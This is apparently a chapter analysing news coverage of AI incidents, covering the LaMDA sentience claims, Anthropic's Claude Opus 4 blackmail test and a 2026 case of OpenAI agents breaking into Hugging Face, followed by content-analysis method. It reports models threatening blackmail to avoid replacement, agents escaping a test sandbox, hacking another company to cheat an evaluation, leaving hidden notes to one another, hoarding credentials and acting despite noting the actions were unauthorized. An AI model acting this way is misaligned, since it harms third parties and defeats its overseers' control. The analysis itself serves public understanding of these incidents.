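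The LaMDA interview that people read was assembled from nine separate conversations held over two days in March. Lemoine and an unnamed colleague explained their method in a note at the end of *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, an internal Google document. They had shortened the conversations, sometimes changed the order of the exchanges, and rewritten some of their own questions, marking those "[edited]". Where they had typed "continue" or "go on", they had sometimes joined the chatbot's replies into a single answer. The version that Lemoine (2022) published has a shorter note at the top, which says that they had stitched several sessions together and edited their own prompts "but never LaMDA's responses". That is true of the wording, but the note does not mention that the order had changed.

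Lemoine disclosed the editing to his colleagues and linked the raw transcripts for them. The editing matters because he also reported, in the same document, that LaMDA generated personas whose properties could vary from one conversation to another. Merging nine conversations therefore created one consistent interviewee from material that may not have had one.

Lemoine's questions suggested much of what LaMDA said about being sentient. Near the start, he wrote that he was "generally assuming" LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. The reply began "Absolutely." He marked this question as edited, so the transcript doesn't show what he originally typed. Later he told LaMDA that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person.

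The best-known passage is about being turned off, and Lemoine's questions in it are unedited. He asked what sorts of things LaMDA was afraid of. The program answered that it had never said this out loud before, but that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine's question presupposed a fear but did not suggest which one. He then introduced the comparison with death, asking whether being turned off would be something like it, and the program replied that it would be "exactly like death". News reports seldom dwelt on the rest of the first answer, in which the program said it feared being turned off "to help me focus on helping others", a phrase that is difficult to interpret.

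Other passages in the transcript give a reader reason to distrust this one. In his next question, Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA often claimed to have done things he knew it hadn't, such as being in a classroom. Its other replies included claims that it enjoyed time with friends and family, that it meditated every day, and that anyone who looked at its code would find variables for its emotions. Lemoine answered the last of these by saying it was "not quite that easy". A system that produces fluent false statements about its own life may still have feelings, but its statements about them are poor evidence that it does.

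Google's spokeswoman, quoted by the philosophers Curtis and Savulescu, gave a similar explanation. She said LaMDA tended to "follow along with prompts and leading questions", and that the company had told Lemoine the evidence did not support his claims. Most specialists sided with Google. In *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, Kahn (2022) wrote that the one thing AI researchers could agree on was that "Blake Lemoine is wrong". Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* adds that he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist. By the end of July, Prater (2022) was describing him as a former engineer whom Google had fired.

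Lemoine had one good reply, which he put in his document before the story broke. He cited the philosopher John Searle, who had said in a talk at Google that there was no formal framework for questions about sentience. His colleague also told LaMDA that there was no conclusive test for it. If so, the experts could not prove Lemoine wrong as a publication date proves NDTV wrong. They could only show that a chatbot without feelings would be expected to produce the same transcript. An editor can't fix an unsupported inference with a correction notice, because the inference may still turn out to be true.

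An editor can make clear whose inference it is. Tiku's headline does this with the word "thinks", although her subheading brought in "a ghost in the machine". *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) has both "reportedly" and "claiming" before the word "chatbot". Attribution is easy to lose later in an article, however. An NPR story on the site of Michigan Public (2022) reported that LaMDA "told Lemoine it sometimes gets lonely". The next sentence was "It is afraid of being turned off." A generous reader will apply "told Lemoine" to both sentences, but read on its own, the second is a statement of fact by NPR.

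A broadcast interview transcribed by Rev made this worse. The presenter read out LaMDA's two answers about being turned off as one, leaving out Lemoine's question about death, so LaMDA seemed to have raised the subject unasked. The presenter then asked the journalist Zoe Kleinman, "Are we talking about a sentient being?"

Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported that the transcript had been edited and rearranged, based on documents the Washington Post had obtained. The NESS's *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022) pointed out how closely the story followed a film plot in which the engineer would free the AI from its "evil corporate overlords". This plot adds a rescuer to the imprisonment metaphor, which was already present in the transcript, where LaMDA spoke of feeling "trapped and alone".

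### Claude's blackmail test, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it had tested the model. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider "the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals". The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

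The card reports that Claude attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs in a version of the test where the emails described the new system as more capable than Claude and as sharing its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. In all these versions, the testers had left the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting being replaced. Anthropic reported that the model strongly preferred ethical methods when they were available, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

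Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. That description and the 84 percent rate can both be true, because the rate comes from a scenario that people built to draw the behavior out. It is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail somebody in an ordinary office.

Seven news stories from that week or soon after all mention the test or its fictional setting in the text. Fortune (2025) did so in its opening summary, and Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* did so in its second paragraph. Only IBTimes UK put the test in its headline, *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*. It also reported that the model had "no ethical alternatives available", but under the subheading "When Claude Fought Back".

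| Story | What the headline told readers | Where the test appeared |
|---|---|---|
| IBTimes UK | threats "in Shutdown Test" | headline and text |
| Fortune | blackmail to avoid a shutdown | text |
| Axios | an "ability to deceive and blackmail" | text |
| The Decoder | Claude "blackmailed an engineer" | text |
| Ynetnews | it tried to blackmail "its creators" | text |
| Fox Business | it "resorts to blackmail" | text |
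| PC Gamer | blackmail in 84 percent of runs | text |

Headlines about the blackmail test misled readers in different ways. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* presented a repeated test as a single past event with a victim. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* evoked Frankenstein with "its creators", although the engineer was a fictional employee of a fictional company. PC Gamer put the percentage in its headline, *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, but said only in the article that it "requires context". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is easier to defend, because a constructed test can show an ability. The frequency of blackmail in such a test doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

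More seriously, The Decoder's text describes another scenario, in which the model believed it had got out of Anthropic's servers, as a case of Claude "showing a mind of its own". But the testers had told the model that it was already out and instructed it to continue setting itself up. Anthropic attributed the result to the model deferring too much to instructions, which is nearly the opposite of having a mind of its own. The Decoder added that the model made backups and kept a log of its "ethical decisions" during this supposed escape. In the system card, those details belong to a different test, in which the model found evidence that its makers planned to retrain it for a Russian mercenary group.

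The motive is better documented in this case than in the other two. The model made its threats explicitly conditional on the replacement going ahead, made them more often when the new system's values differed from its own, and nearly always described openly what it was doing. "To avoid being replaced" therefore fairly describes the model's aim in the test. The Fox Business story opened by saying that the model can blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", which adds a personality that nobody had tested for.

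The finding also matters even though the emails were fictional, because testing what a model does when cornered in a real situation would need a real victim. Anthropic followed it in June 2025 with a study of 16 leading models from various developers. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes fictional companies in which the models had harmless business goals, sensitive information and the means to send emails. Every model showed some form of agentic misalignment, the researchers' term for a model that acts against its operator's interests when it can act on its own. Reporters in May could not have known this, and their story was about one company's product. By late June, responsibility seemed to lie with how the whole industry trained its models.

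Anthropic returned to the question in May 2026 with *Teaching Claude why*, which considers two possible causes. Later training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the behavior might have come from the model's first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, and later training failed to remove it. The researchers now think the second explanation is largely responsible. At the time of Claude 4, almost all of the company's alignment training was ordinary chat, with no tasks in which the model used tools and acted on its own. When the researchers repeated a small version of that training, it barely reduced the misbehavior.

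Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company's post on X, which named "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving" as the original cause. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) narrows this to fiction and omits the caution of the phrase "most likely learned", which the article quotes. It also leaves out the company's admission that its own training had a gap. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. That shows such texts can change how a model behaves, but it is weaker evidence that stories of wicked AIs caused the original behavior.

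Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which The Next Web (2026) dates to October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail on the June 2025 evaluation. Claude Opus 4 had scored as high as 96 percent. That figure and the 84 percent come from different tests, so they do not show Claude getting worse. Anthropic found that training on scenarios close to the test could lower the score without improving behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came near zero that way, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The company also acknowledged that its methods cannot yet rule out a model choosing to do something catastrophic. A reassuring headline such as "Claude no longer blackmails people" would leave out a finding's conditions as thoroughly as the alarming headlines of 2025 did.

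### The grid, and where the strong words came from

For each case, the grid compares a news account with the account of someone who worked on the system or spoke for its maker.

| Account | Recorded event | Verbs | Implied motive | Who is held responsible | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV | researchers changed a training setup | "shut down", "defied" | defiance | the bots | pull the plug |
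| Lewis, to Snopes | the same change | "stopped", "used" | none beyond the assigned goal | the researchers | reward good English |
| Michigan Public | replies to Lemoine's questions | "gets lonely", "is afraid" | wish to go on living | whoever holds the switch | leave it on |
| Google's spokeswoman | the same replies | "follow along" | none | the user who leads it | discount the answers |
| Fox Business | threats in a constructed test | "resorts to", "isn't afraid" | self-preservation, with some relish | the model | restrain it |
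| Anthropic | the same threats | "attempt to blackmail" | self-preservation, within the test | the developer's training | train it differently |

The two accounts use almost entirely different verbs in the Facebook and LaMDA rows. In the Claude rows, they share the most alarming verb, "blackmail", because Anthropic used it first. In all three stories, reporters could quote an insider for the most dramatic term. Facebook had announced that its agents developed their own language, and a Google engineer called LaMDA sentient. Reporters mostly added the plot around the term, such as an emergency at Facebook or a real victim for Claude.

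A single story can also contain several faults. In early 2026 reporters found AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, apparently asking for private channels where humans couldn't read their messages. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes how a researcher checked the most viral screenshots and found that two led back to human accounts marketing messaging apps, while the third showed a post that did not exist. The third screenshot therefore showed an event that never happened, and the talk of machines conspiring was an inference added to it. Kahn thought the site was dangerous for more mundane reasons, including an unsecured database that exposed 1.5 million keys to software services.

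Batra, who had been through this in 2017, told Kahn that it felt like watching the same movie again. Facebook's bots had drifted from English because they were still learning and training rewarded the drift. But the Moltbook agents ran on finished models, so Kahn thought they were more likely imitating science fiction and Reddit. Batra suspected that their training text also included the coverage of his own experiment, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Anthropic's system card had already reported a small case of this kind, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because its training text included transcripts from the company's own published research on deception.

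## Case report: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A reporter who wrote that month about an AI escaping was describing a real event with a real victim, whereas no program had escaped in the Facebook, LaMDA, Bing and Claude stories. Most of the argument about the coverage has been over a different word, "rogue", and whether it warns readers or excuses OpenAI.

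### From May to September

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

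Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They had gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). OpenAI was slower to give details, as Fortune pointed out in its headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

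OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a system that nobody had set up for that purpose. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and the hacking tests soon resumed. OpenAI's own alert came only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals.

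A second report came out the same day. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026), they stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

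*There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) summarized further disclosures made in September. OpenAI's agents had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing at their assigned research tasks. They had also sent training and test data to outside services, and OpenAI had found 53 cases involving images that people had uploaded. Axios then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some came from exercises in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

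### Who called it "rogue"

OpenAI's July statement calls the event a "security incident" in its title and "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its text. It does not use the words "rogue" or "escape". OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and wrote that they had found secret information they could use to "cheat the evaluation".

Within two days, several news organizations had attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, which had not written it. The New York Times story by Conger, which The Nightly ran as *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*, begins by reporting that OpenAI "said Tuesday" that two models "went rogue". The German broadcaster DW ran Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, which was based on three wire services. The BBC's headline also began with "OpenAI says", and put quotation marks around "unprecedented",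 which OpenAI had written, but not around "went rogue". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called it "more evocatively-titled" than OpenAI's own. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* went further and presented the word as part of an excuse.

A paraphrase should not introduce the word "rogue", because people dispute whether it implies a motive. An editor could defend each of these as a paraphrase, but attributing the word to OpenAI made a journalist's interpretation read like an admission by the company.

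Scientific American published two articles on July 22 that treated the word "rogue" differently. Cameron's (2026) news report, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, said that the agent "ran amok" and, using the imprisonment metaphor, that it "freed itself from confinement". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, warned that "rogue" suggests an agent that "rebelled or became malicious", and reported that experts thought the reality was more complicated. The article still described the agent as escaping, though from a test environment and in pursuit of a benchmark. The magazine gave search engines a different title for this article, "What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack", so many people would have seen the word before reading the objection to it.

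Fortune's wording changed. Early on July 22 it ran Nusca (2026) under the headline *OpenAI: Our models accidentally compromised Hugging Face*. OpenAI had not used the word "accidentally". It is fair to the company, which did not plan the break-in, but it fits badly with the agents' days of persistent work. By August the magazine, like other outlets, was using the language of rogues and escape. It published Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and a photo caption saying that OpenAI's agents "escaped its control". The programmer Willison (2026) kept closer to the accident frame, filing his posts on the break-in under "accidental-cyberattacks".

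The headline of TIME's article, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), makes the company the subject and implies that it was supposed to be in charge. The article itself is less consistent. A subheading refers to "mischievous agents", and in one passage they "get up to no good".

Reuters used the language closest to that of a prison break. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, it described a "rogue agent that began escaping on July 9" and reported that notes found in OpenAI's systems discussed how agents could "free themselves" from the company's internal constraints. Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter as its source for the notes, and could not establish a link between them and the Hugging Face attack. Without the text of the notes, readers can't tell whether "free themselves" was an agent's wording or somebody else's description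 of instructions for getting around a technical limit.

### Have we seen this movie before?

The film comparisons began before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents these were. Under Hugging Face's July 16 announcement, one reader commented that the break-in was "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied, "Terminator 3, but yeah."

Professional writers then used similar language. Newport's *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?* collected some of the early coverage, including an AP story that included the joke "James Cameron did warn us", even though the AP advises its reporters against giving AI human traits. A news feature, excerpted by OODA Loop as *How the Futuristic Hack by Rogue OpenAI Models Unfolded*, compared the agents to high school students hacking a textbook company to cheat on a final exam, then called the twist something from "a sci-fi novel".

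The columnist Clarence Page made the fullest comparison to films in *AI bots are busting loose. Have we seen this movie before?* (2026), which ran in The Alpena News, a Michigan newspaper. The break-in reminded him of *Metropolis*, *2001*, *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, and he noted that other people had compared it to *Ocean's Eleven*, a film about a casino robbery. But he was suspicious of such comparisons. He doubted "just how rogue it was", and thought AI companies might be happy for the public to think of these films, since they imply that the companies' models are "just that powerful".

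These films suggest different motives for the agents. The machines in *Terminator* want to destroy people, while the thieves in *Ocean's Eleven* want what is in the vault and would rather not hurt anyone. The robbery is closer to what OpenAI and Hugging Face reported, and the students with the stolen exam are closer still. All three comparisons give the agents human characters, but a reader who pictures cheating students will at least look for the cause in the exam and the people who set it.

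### The literal escape and the implied one

The word "escape" is partly literal here, because the agents' activity crossed a boundary that OpenAI had set around the test. An OpenAI employee used similar language, telling Booth that "Models have broken out of sandboxes before" and that the company tries to patch each gap.

FAI's *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the models' weights, the huge sets of numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. Someone could have unplugged the right machine. The agents sent out commands, which other people's computers carried out. This puts the case somewhere between a program that only sends a message and one that copies itself elsewhere and keeps running. It also changes the remedy, because there was no escaped model to recapture. OpenAI's first response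 was to start stopping the test runs. The commentary explains all this, but its title still describes the agents as on the loose.

"Escape" also implies that the agents wanted to be out, but the evidence mostly suggests they had other aims. The excerpts OpenAI published from the agents' reasoning are overwhelmingly about tasks, answers and how to get a passing grade. Internet access was a means to those ends. From July 13 the agents turned back toward OpenAI's own internal network and worked their way further into it, which fits poorly with the image of an escaped prisoner.

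OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. One wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A program that gathers access for its own sake is worrying whether or not it wants anything. The prison story distracts from this by making the wish for freedom the frightening part.

### Did the agents do what they were asked?

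Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected bluntly to the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that the agent's way out "was to cheat, basically". He spoke the day after OpenAI's first statement, five weeks before the company published its findings.

Many of those findings support him. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and prompted them to attack software. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another. OpenAI also found that the main model had increasingly looked for improper shortcuts during an earlier training run, and that the training had reinforced this. The agents were doing the same thing on a much larger scale.

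The assignment did not include Hugging Face, and some of the agents acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another wrote that the user had asked it to attack the test's target, "not external HF", and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent carried on as if it had received permission. Other agents read the same notes and refused to take part. One wrote that the board "shows people gaining" access and called this "clearly unethical. We won't."

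OpenAI called the behavior misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company intended, and named four patterns that contributed to it: cheating for rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization and adopting other agents' goals. None of these requires malice, and the last is particularly hard to reconcile with Woodward's account, because an agent that adopts another agent's goals is no longer doing what its user asked.

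Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read online that the test would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra cheating did not raise their scores.

Woodward's objection is therefore right about the goal but wrong about the method. He used the word "cheat" himself, which implies that a rule was broken. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made about the right distinction on the same day. He told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals. He said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay".

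### A warning or an excuse

The journalist Eoin Higgins argues that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" excuses the company. He takes the word to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited, and says the agents did things that were unexpected "but not restricted". That is wrong about Hugging Face, where OpenAI had cut off direct internet access and the agents got around the controls. It may be closer to right about the September incidents, which mostly involved ordinary web research. Even there, Higgins relies heavily on a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that mentioned the agents' "use of internet access", and that phrase doesn't show what they were forbidden to do.

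Higgins is more persuasive about grammar. He objects to an OpenAI post reporting that agents sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The sentence makes the agents its subject, where the company might have been, though it doesn't use the word "rogue".

The writer Eryk Salvaggio made the same complaint a month earlier in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, with more attention to the technical reports. He argues that OpenAI switched off the safety mechanisms, set tasks that had no answer and "no way to quit", and left a door open. Accounts that omit those decisions describe what he calls a "system from nowhere". He also warns against picturing 1,200 agents as 1,200 minds, because they were mostly one model running many times. Even Salvaggio uses these metaphors, calling the model "off leash" and comparing the service that provided software for the test to "a prison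 store".

OpenAI's findings support much of Salvaggio's argument. The company admitted that its monitoring did not cover these tests, and estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that giving the agents the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which readers who think of the agents as rebels would have little reason to expect. But Salvaggio also quotes a log from METR's report in which an agent called the attack "outside intended scope" and then went ahead because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". OpenAI's negligence explains why nothing stopped that agent, but the log doesn't show an agent following orders.

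Other critics go further and treat "rogue" as OpenAI's own strategy. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called talk of autonomy and intent "a convenient framing" for the company on a program listed as AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel summed up the companies' message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". OpenAI's July statement repeatedly made the models the subject of its sentences, but journalists added "rogue". A likely reason is that reporters on deadline have to be fast, as Klingebiel says.

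People who defend the alarming vocabulary are often just as hard on the company. Hobbhahn accepted "rogue" and then said of OpenAI, "You have to be able to contain it." Hashim, in *OpenAI's rogue agents are a wake-up call*, took the break-in as evidence that nobody can reliably curb very powerful systems. The Nation's summary of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers to be afraid "and regulate aggressively". In March, the AI researcher David Krueger had already written in Fortune (2026) that AI systems were "literally going rogue", after more than a decade of being told that this was science fiction. For writers like these, milder wording would hide the most important fact, that the people in charge had been unable to keep control.

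"Loss of control" makes that point without implying a particular motive, and it raises the question of whose control was lost. Booth reports that observers called this the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario, and OpenAI described the episode as a "warning shot" about such incidents. Readers may still take the phrase to mean that nobody could have stopped the agents, which would be an exaggeration, because OpenAI did stop them once it noticed.

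The word "rogue" did not stop authorities from questioning OpenAI. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company demanding more information, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, CyberScoop reported. But lawyers are trained to ask who is responsible, so their reaction may not show how the word affects ordinary readers. Experiments would be needed to test whether it changes whom those readers blame.

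### Was the scare staged?

Some people suspected almost at once that OpenAI was enjoying the attention. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, thought both companies came out of it looking a little too good. By September the suspicion had grown into a broader theory. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents escaping attract press coverage and impress investors. Hussain (2026) reported in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* on an investigation claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic had hyped such scares while arguing for rules that only giant companies could afford to follow.

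The theory appealed to people on both the left and the right. On the left, Atal Ahmadzai's *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), in Foreign Policy In Focus, accused corporations of orchestrating a panic to get regulation that protects the powerful. On the right, The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* described Anthropic's public warnings as corporate manipulation of opinion. The New American asked in the headline of Kyrylenko (2026), *The "Rogue AI" Scare*, whether the scare was a "New Globalist Push".

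The evidence that the incident happened is strong, though OpenAI could still have exploited it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and went to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. An executive at Modal, another company caught up in the incident, confirmed part of the story to Reuters. The METR and Redwood researchers examined the agents' behavior for themselves. Alderson asked whether this was "a very bad marketing stunt" in the full title of the post *The first known runaway AI agent*, but judged the account "incredibly feasible" given what current models can do. A stunt would also have harmed OpenAI. The incident brought the company a subpoena, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

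Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, offers a better way to be skeptical, because his analysis doesn't depend on anyone having faked anything. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responded to reports that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack. He recognized a story that has circulated in American cybersecurity policy for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and federal officials will act only afterward unless the scenario frightens them into acting sooner. Journalists contribute by treating the scenario, and the seriousness of the people who worry about it, as evidence of the threat.

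Nine days later, in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026), Lawson examined a newsletter post by the AI critic Gary Marcus titled "U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents". The post combined several recent reports, including one about AI agents getting into bank accounts and another about cyberattacks in Japan. Lawson sees three tactics in such writing: conflation, strategic ambiguity and appropriation. Conflation is easy to see after the Hugging Face break-in. The term "AI attack" covers both a criminal who uses an AI tool and an agent that leaves a test without anyone's direction. These are different problems, but listing them together makes each look like further proof of the other.

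Lawson's criticism applies best to predictions. A forecast that agents will soon cut off power and water needs its own evidence, even though the July break-in was real. The criticism doesn't show that the break-in was unimportant, because the thirty years of failed predictions that Lawson discusses were about imagined attacks, and this attack was recorded in a log.

### Five incidents on one grid

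The accounts in this table are the alarmed ones, which most readers would have met first.

| Incident | Recorded event | Verbs | Implied motive | Who is held responsible | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bots, 2017 | researchers stopped runs in which bots drifted from English | "shut down", "defied" | defiance | the bots | pull the plug |
| LaMDA, 2022 | a chatbot wrote of fear and loneliness in answer to leading questions | "gets lonely", "is afraid" | wish to go on living | whoever holds the switch | leave it on |
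| Bing, 2023 | a chatbot wrote of freedom in a role a columnist requested, and insulted other users | "wants", "threaten" | longing to escape, spite | the chatbot | confine it, or let it out |
| Claude, 2025 | a model chose blackmail in most runs of a fictional test | "blackmailed", "resorts to" | self-preservation | the model | restrain it |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | agents left a test environment and entered another company's systems | "went rogue", "freed itself" | rebellion, wish for freedom | the agents | build stronger walls |

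Headlines about Facebook's bots in 2017 and OpenAI's agents in 2026 both described machines defying their makers, although Facebook's bots had drifted into gibberish and OpenAI's agents had hacked a company. A reader who had learned from the 2017 case that such headlines are nonsense would have badly misjudged the 2026 incident.

The evidence about motive varies just as much, from a bargaining score for Facebook's bots to Claude's explicit threats. The Hugging Face agents left the fullest record of the five. It shows them mostly trying to pass an exam, a different motive from the one "freed itself" suggests.

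In the earlier cases, reporters could usually attribute the strongest word to a company, an engineer or a chatbot. In 2026 they used their own word and attributed it to OpenAI. Five cases can't show that this change is a trend, and dramatic language is expected in these five because dramatic coverage made them famous. Booth mentions another OpenAI deployment that got out of its sandbox, which the company disclosed the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. That incident is not in the table because it never became a famous story. Salvaggio refers to "hundreds of breathless headlines" about rogue AI, and he may be right, but he did not count them or the sober ones. To learn how common such language is, researchers have to sample stories regardless of fame and code every one by the same rules.

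The cases also don't show how the stories affected readers. Newport wrote that he had received more emails about Hugging Face than about any other recent AI story he could remember. The word "rogue" may have frightened his correspondents, or it may have been the news that AI agents had hacked a company, which would be alarming in any wording.

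## Counting frames and metaphors by hand

Content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts, can test claims such as Eryk Salvaggio's about breathless headlines. In manual content analysis, people read every article and record whether it mentions a risk, quotes a company or compares AI to a monster. Several teams have done this for AI news, and most of their counts contradict the belief that it is mainly alarmist. The counts are easy to misread, though, because a category called "Frankenstein monster" can include ordinary stories about lost jobs.

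### From a search to a percentage

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, lay out the usual steps clearly. They searched two databases for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in five newspapers, from January 2009 to September 2018, and reported finding 2,485 articles. That was too many to read closely, so they drew a random sample of 399, taking articles from each newspaper and each year in proportion to how many it had published. A sample like this keeps the proportions of the original pile, even lopsided ones. The New York Times had published 1,475 of the articles and the New York Post, a tabloid, only 14, so the results mostly describe the Times. (The researchers' figures for the five papers add up to 2,211. The shortfall is exactly the Los Angeles Times's 274 articles, so they may have counted that paper twice.)

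The next step is to write a codebook, which lists everything the coders must record and defines each item. Chuan and colleagues separated topics, such as business or ethics, from frames, meaning the perspective from which an article presents its topic. They also listed types of risk, including job losses, privacy, "run-away-train" and "Pandora's Box" (risks that nobody can foresee). The coders used a three-point scale to score how specifically an article discussed each risk or benefit.

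Good definitions are hard to write. A researcher counting stories that call AI "rogue" would have to decide what to do with Eoin Higgins's headline *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, which uses the word to reject it. Other headlines put the word in quotation marks or attribute it to OpenAI. The codebook needs a rule for each case, and the final percentage depends on those rules.

Coders then practice on examples and compare their answers. Next, they separately code the same batch of articles so that the researchers can measure how often they agree. Chuan and colleagues trained three graduate students and tested them on 40 articles. Once the coders agree well enough, they code the whole sample. In the study by Chuan and colleagues, 53 percent of articles discussed at least one benefit of AI and 48 percent at least one risk.

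On average, reporters scored higher for specificity when discussing misuse, job losses and privacy than when discussing any of the benefits, but they were vaguer about runaway technology, unforeseeable risks and threats to human existence. This is probably because a reporter writing about lost jobs in 2018 could name an employer, while one writing about runaway AI had no incident to describe.

### When coders disagree

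In an invented example of how researchers measure agreement, two coders, A and B, read the same 100 headlines and decide whether each contains an escape metaphor.

| | B: escape | B: no escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: escape | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| A: no escape | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The coders agree on 80 of the 100 headlines, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But they would have agreed on many of these by chance. If A had labeled 42 percent of headlines "escape" at random, and B 38 percent, both would have chosen "escape" for about 16 percent of headlines (0.42 × 0.38) and "no escape" for about 36 percent (0.58 × 0.62). Chance would therefore produce agreement of about 0.52.

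Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a similar measure called alpha, advises researchers to rely on values of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.80. By that standard, 0.58 is too low for a published result.

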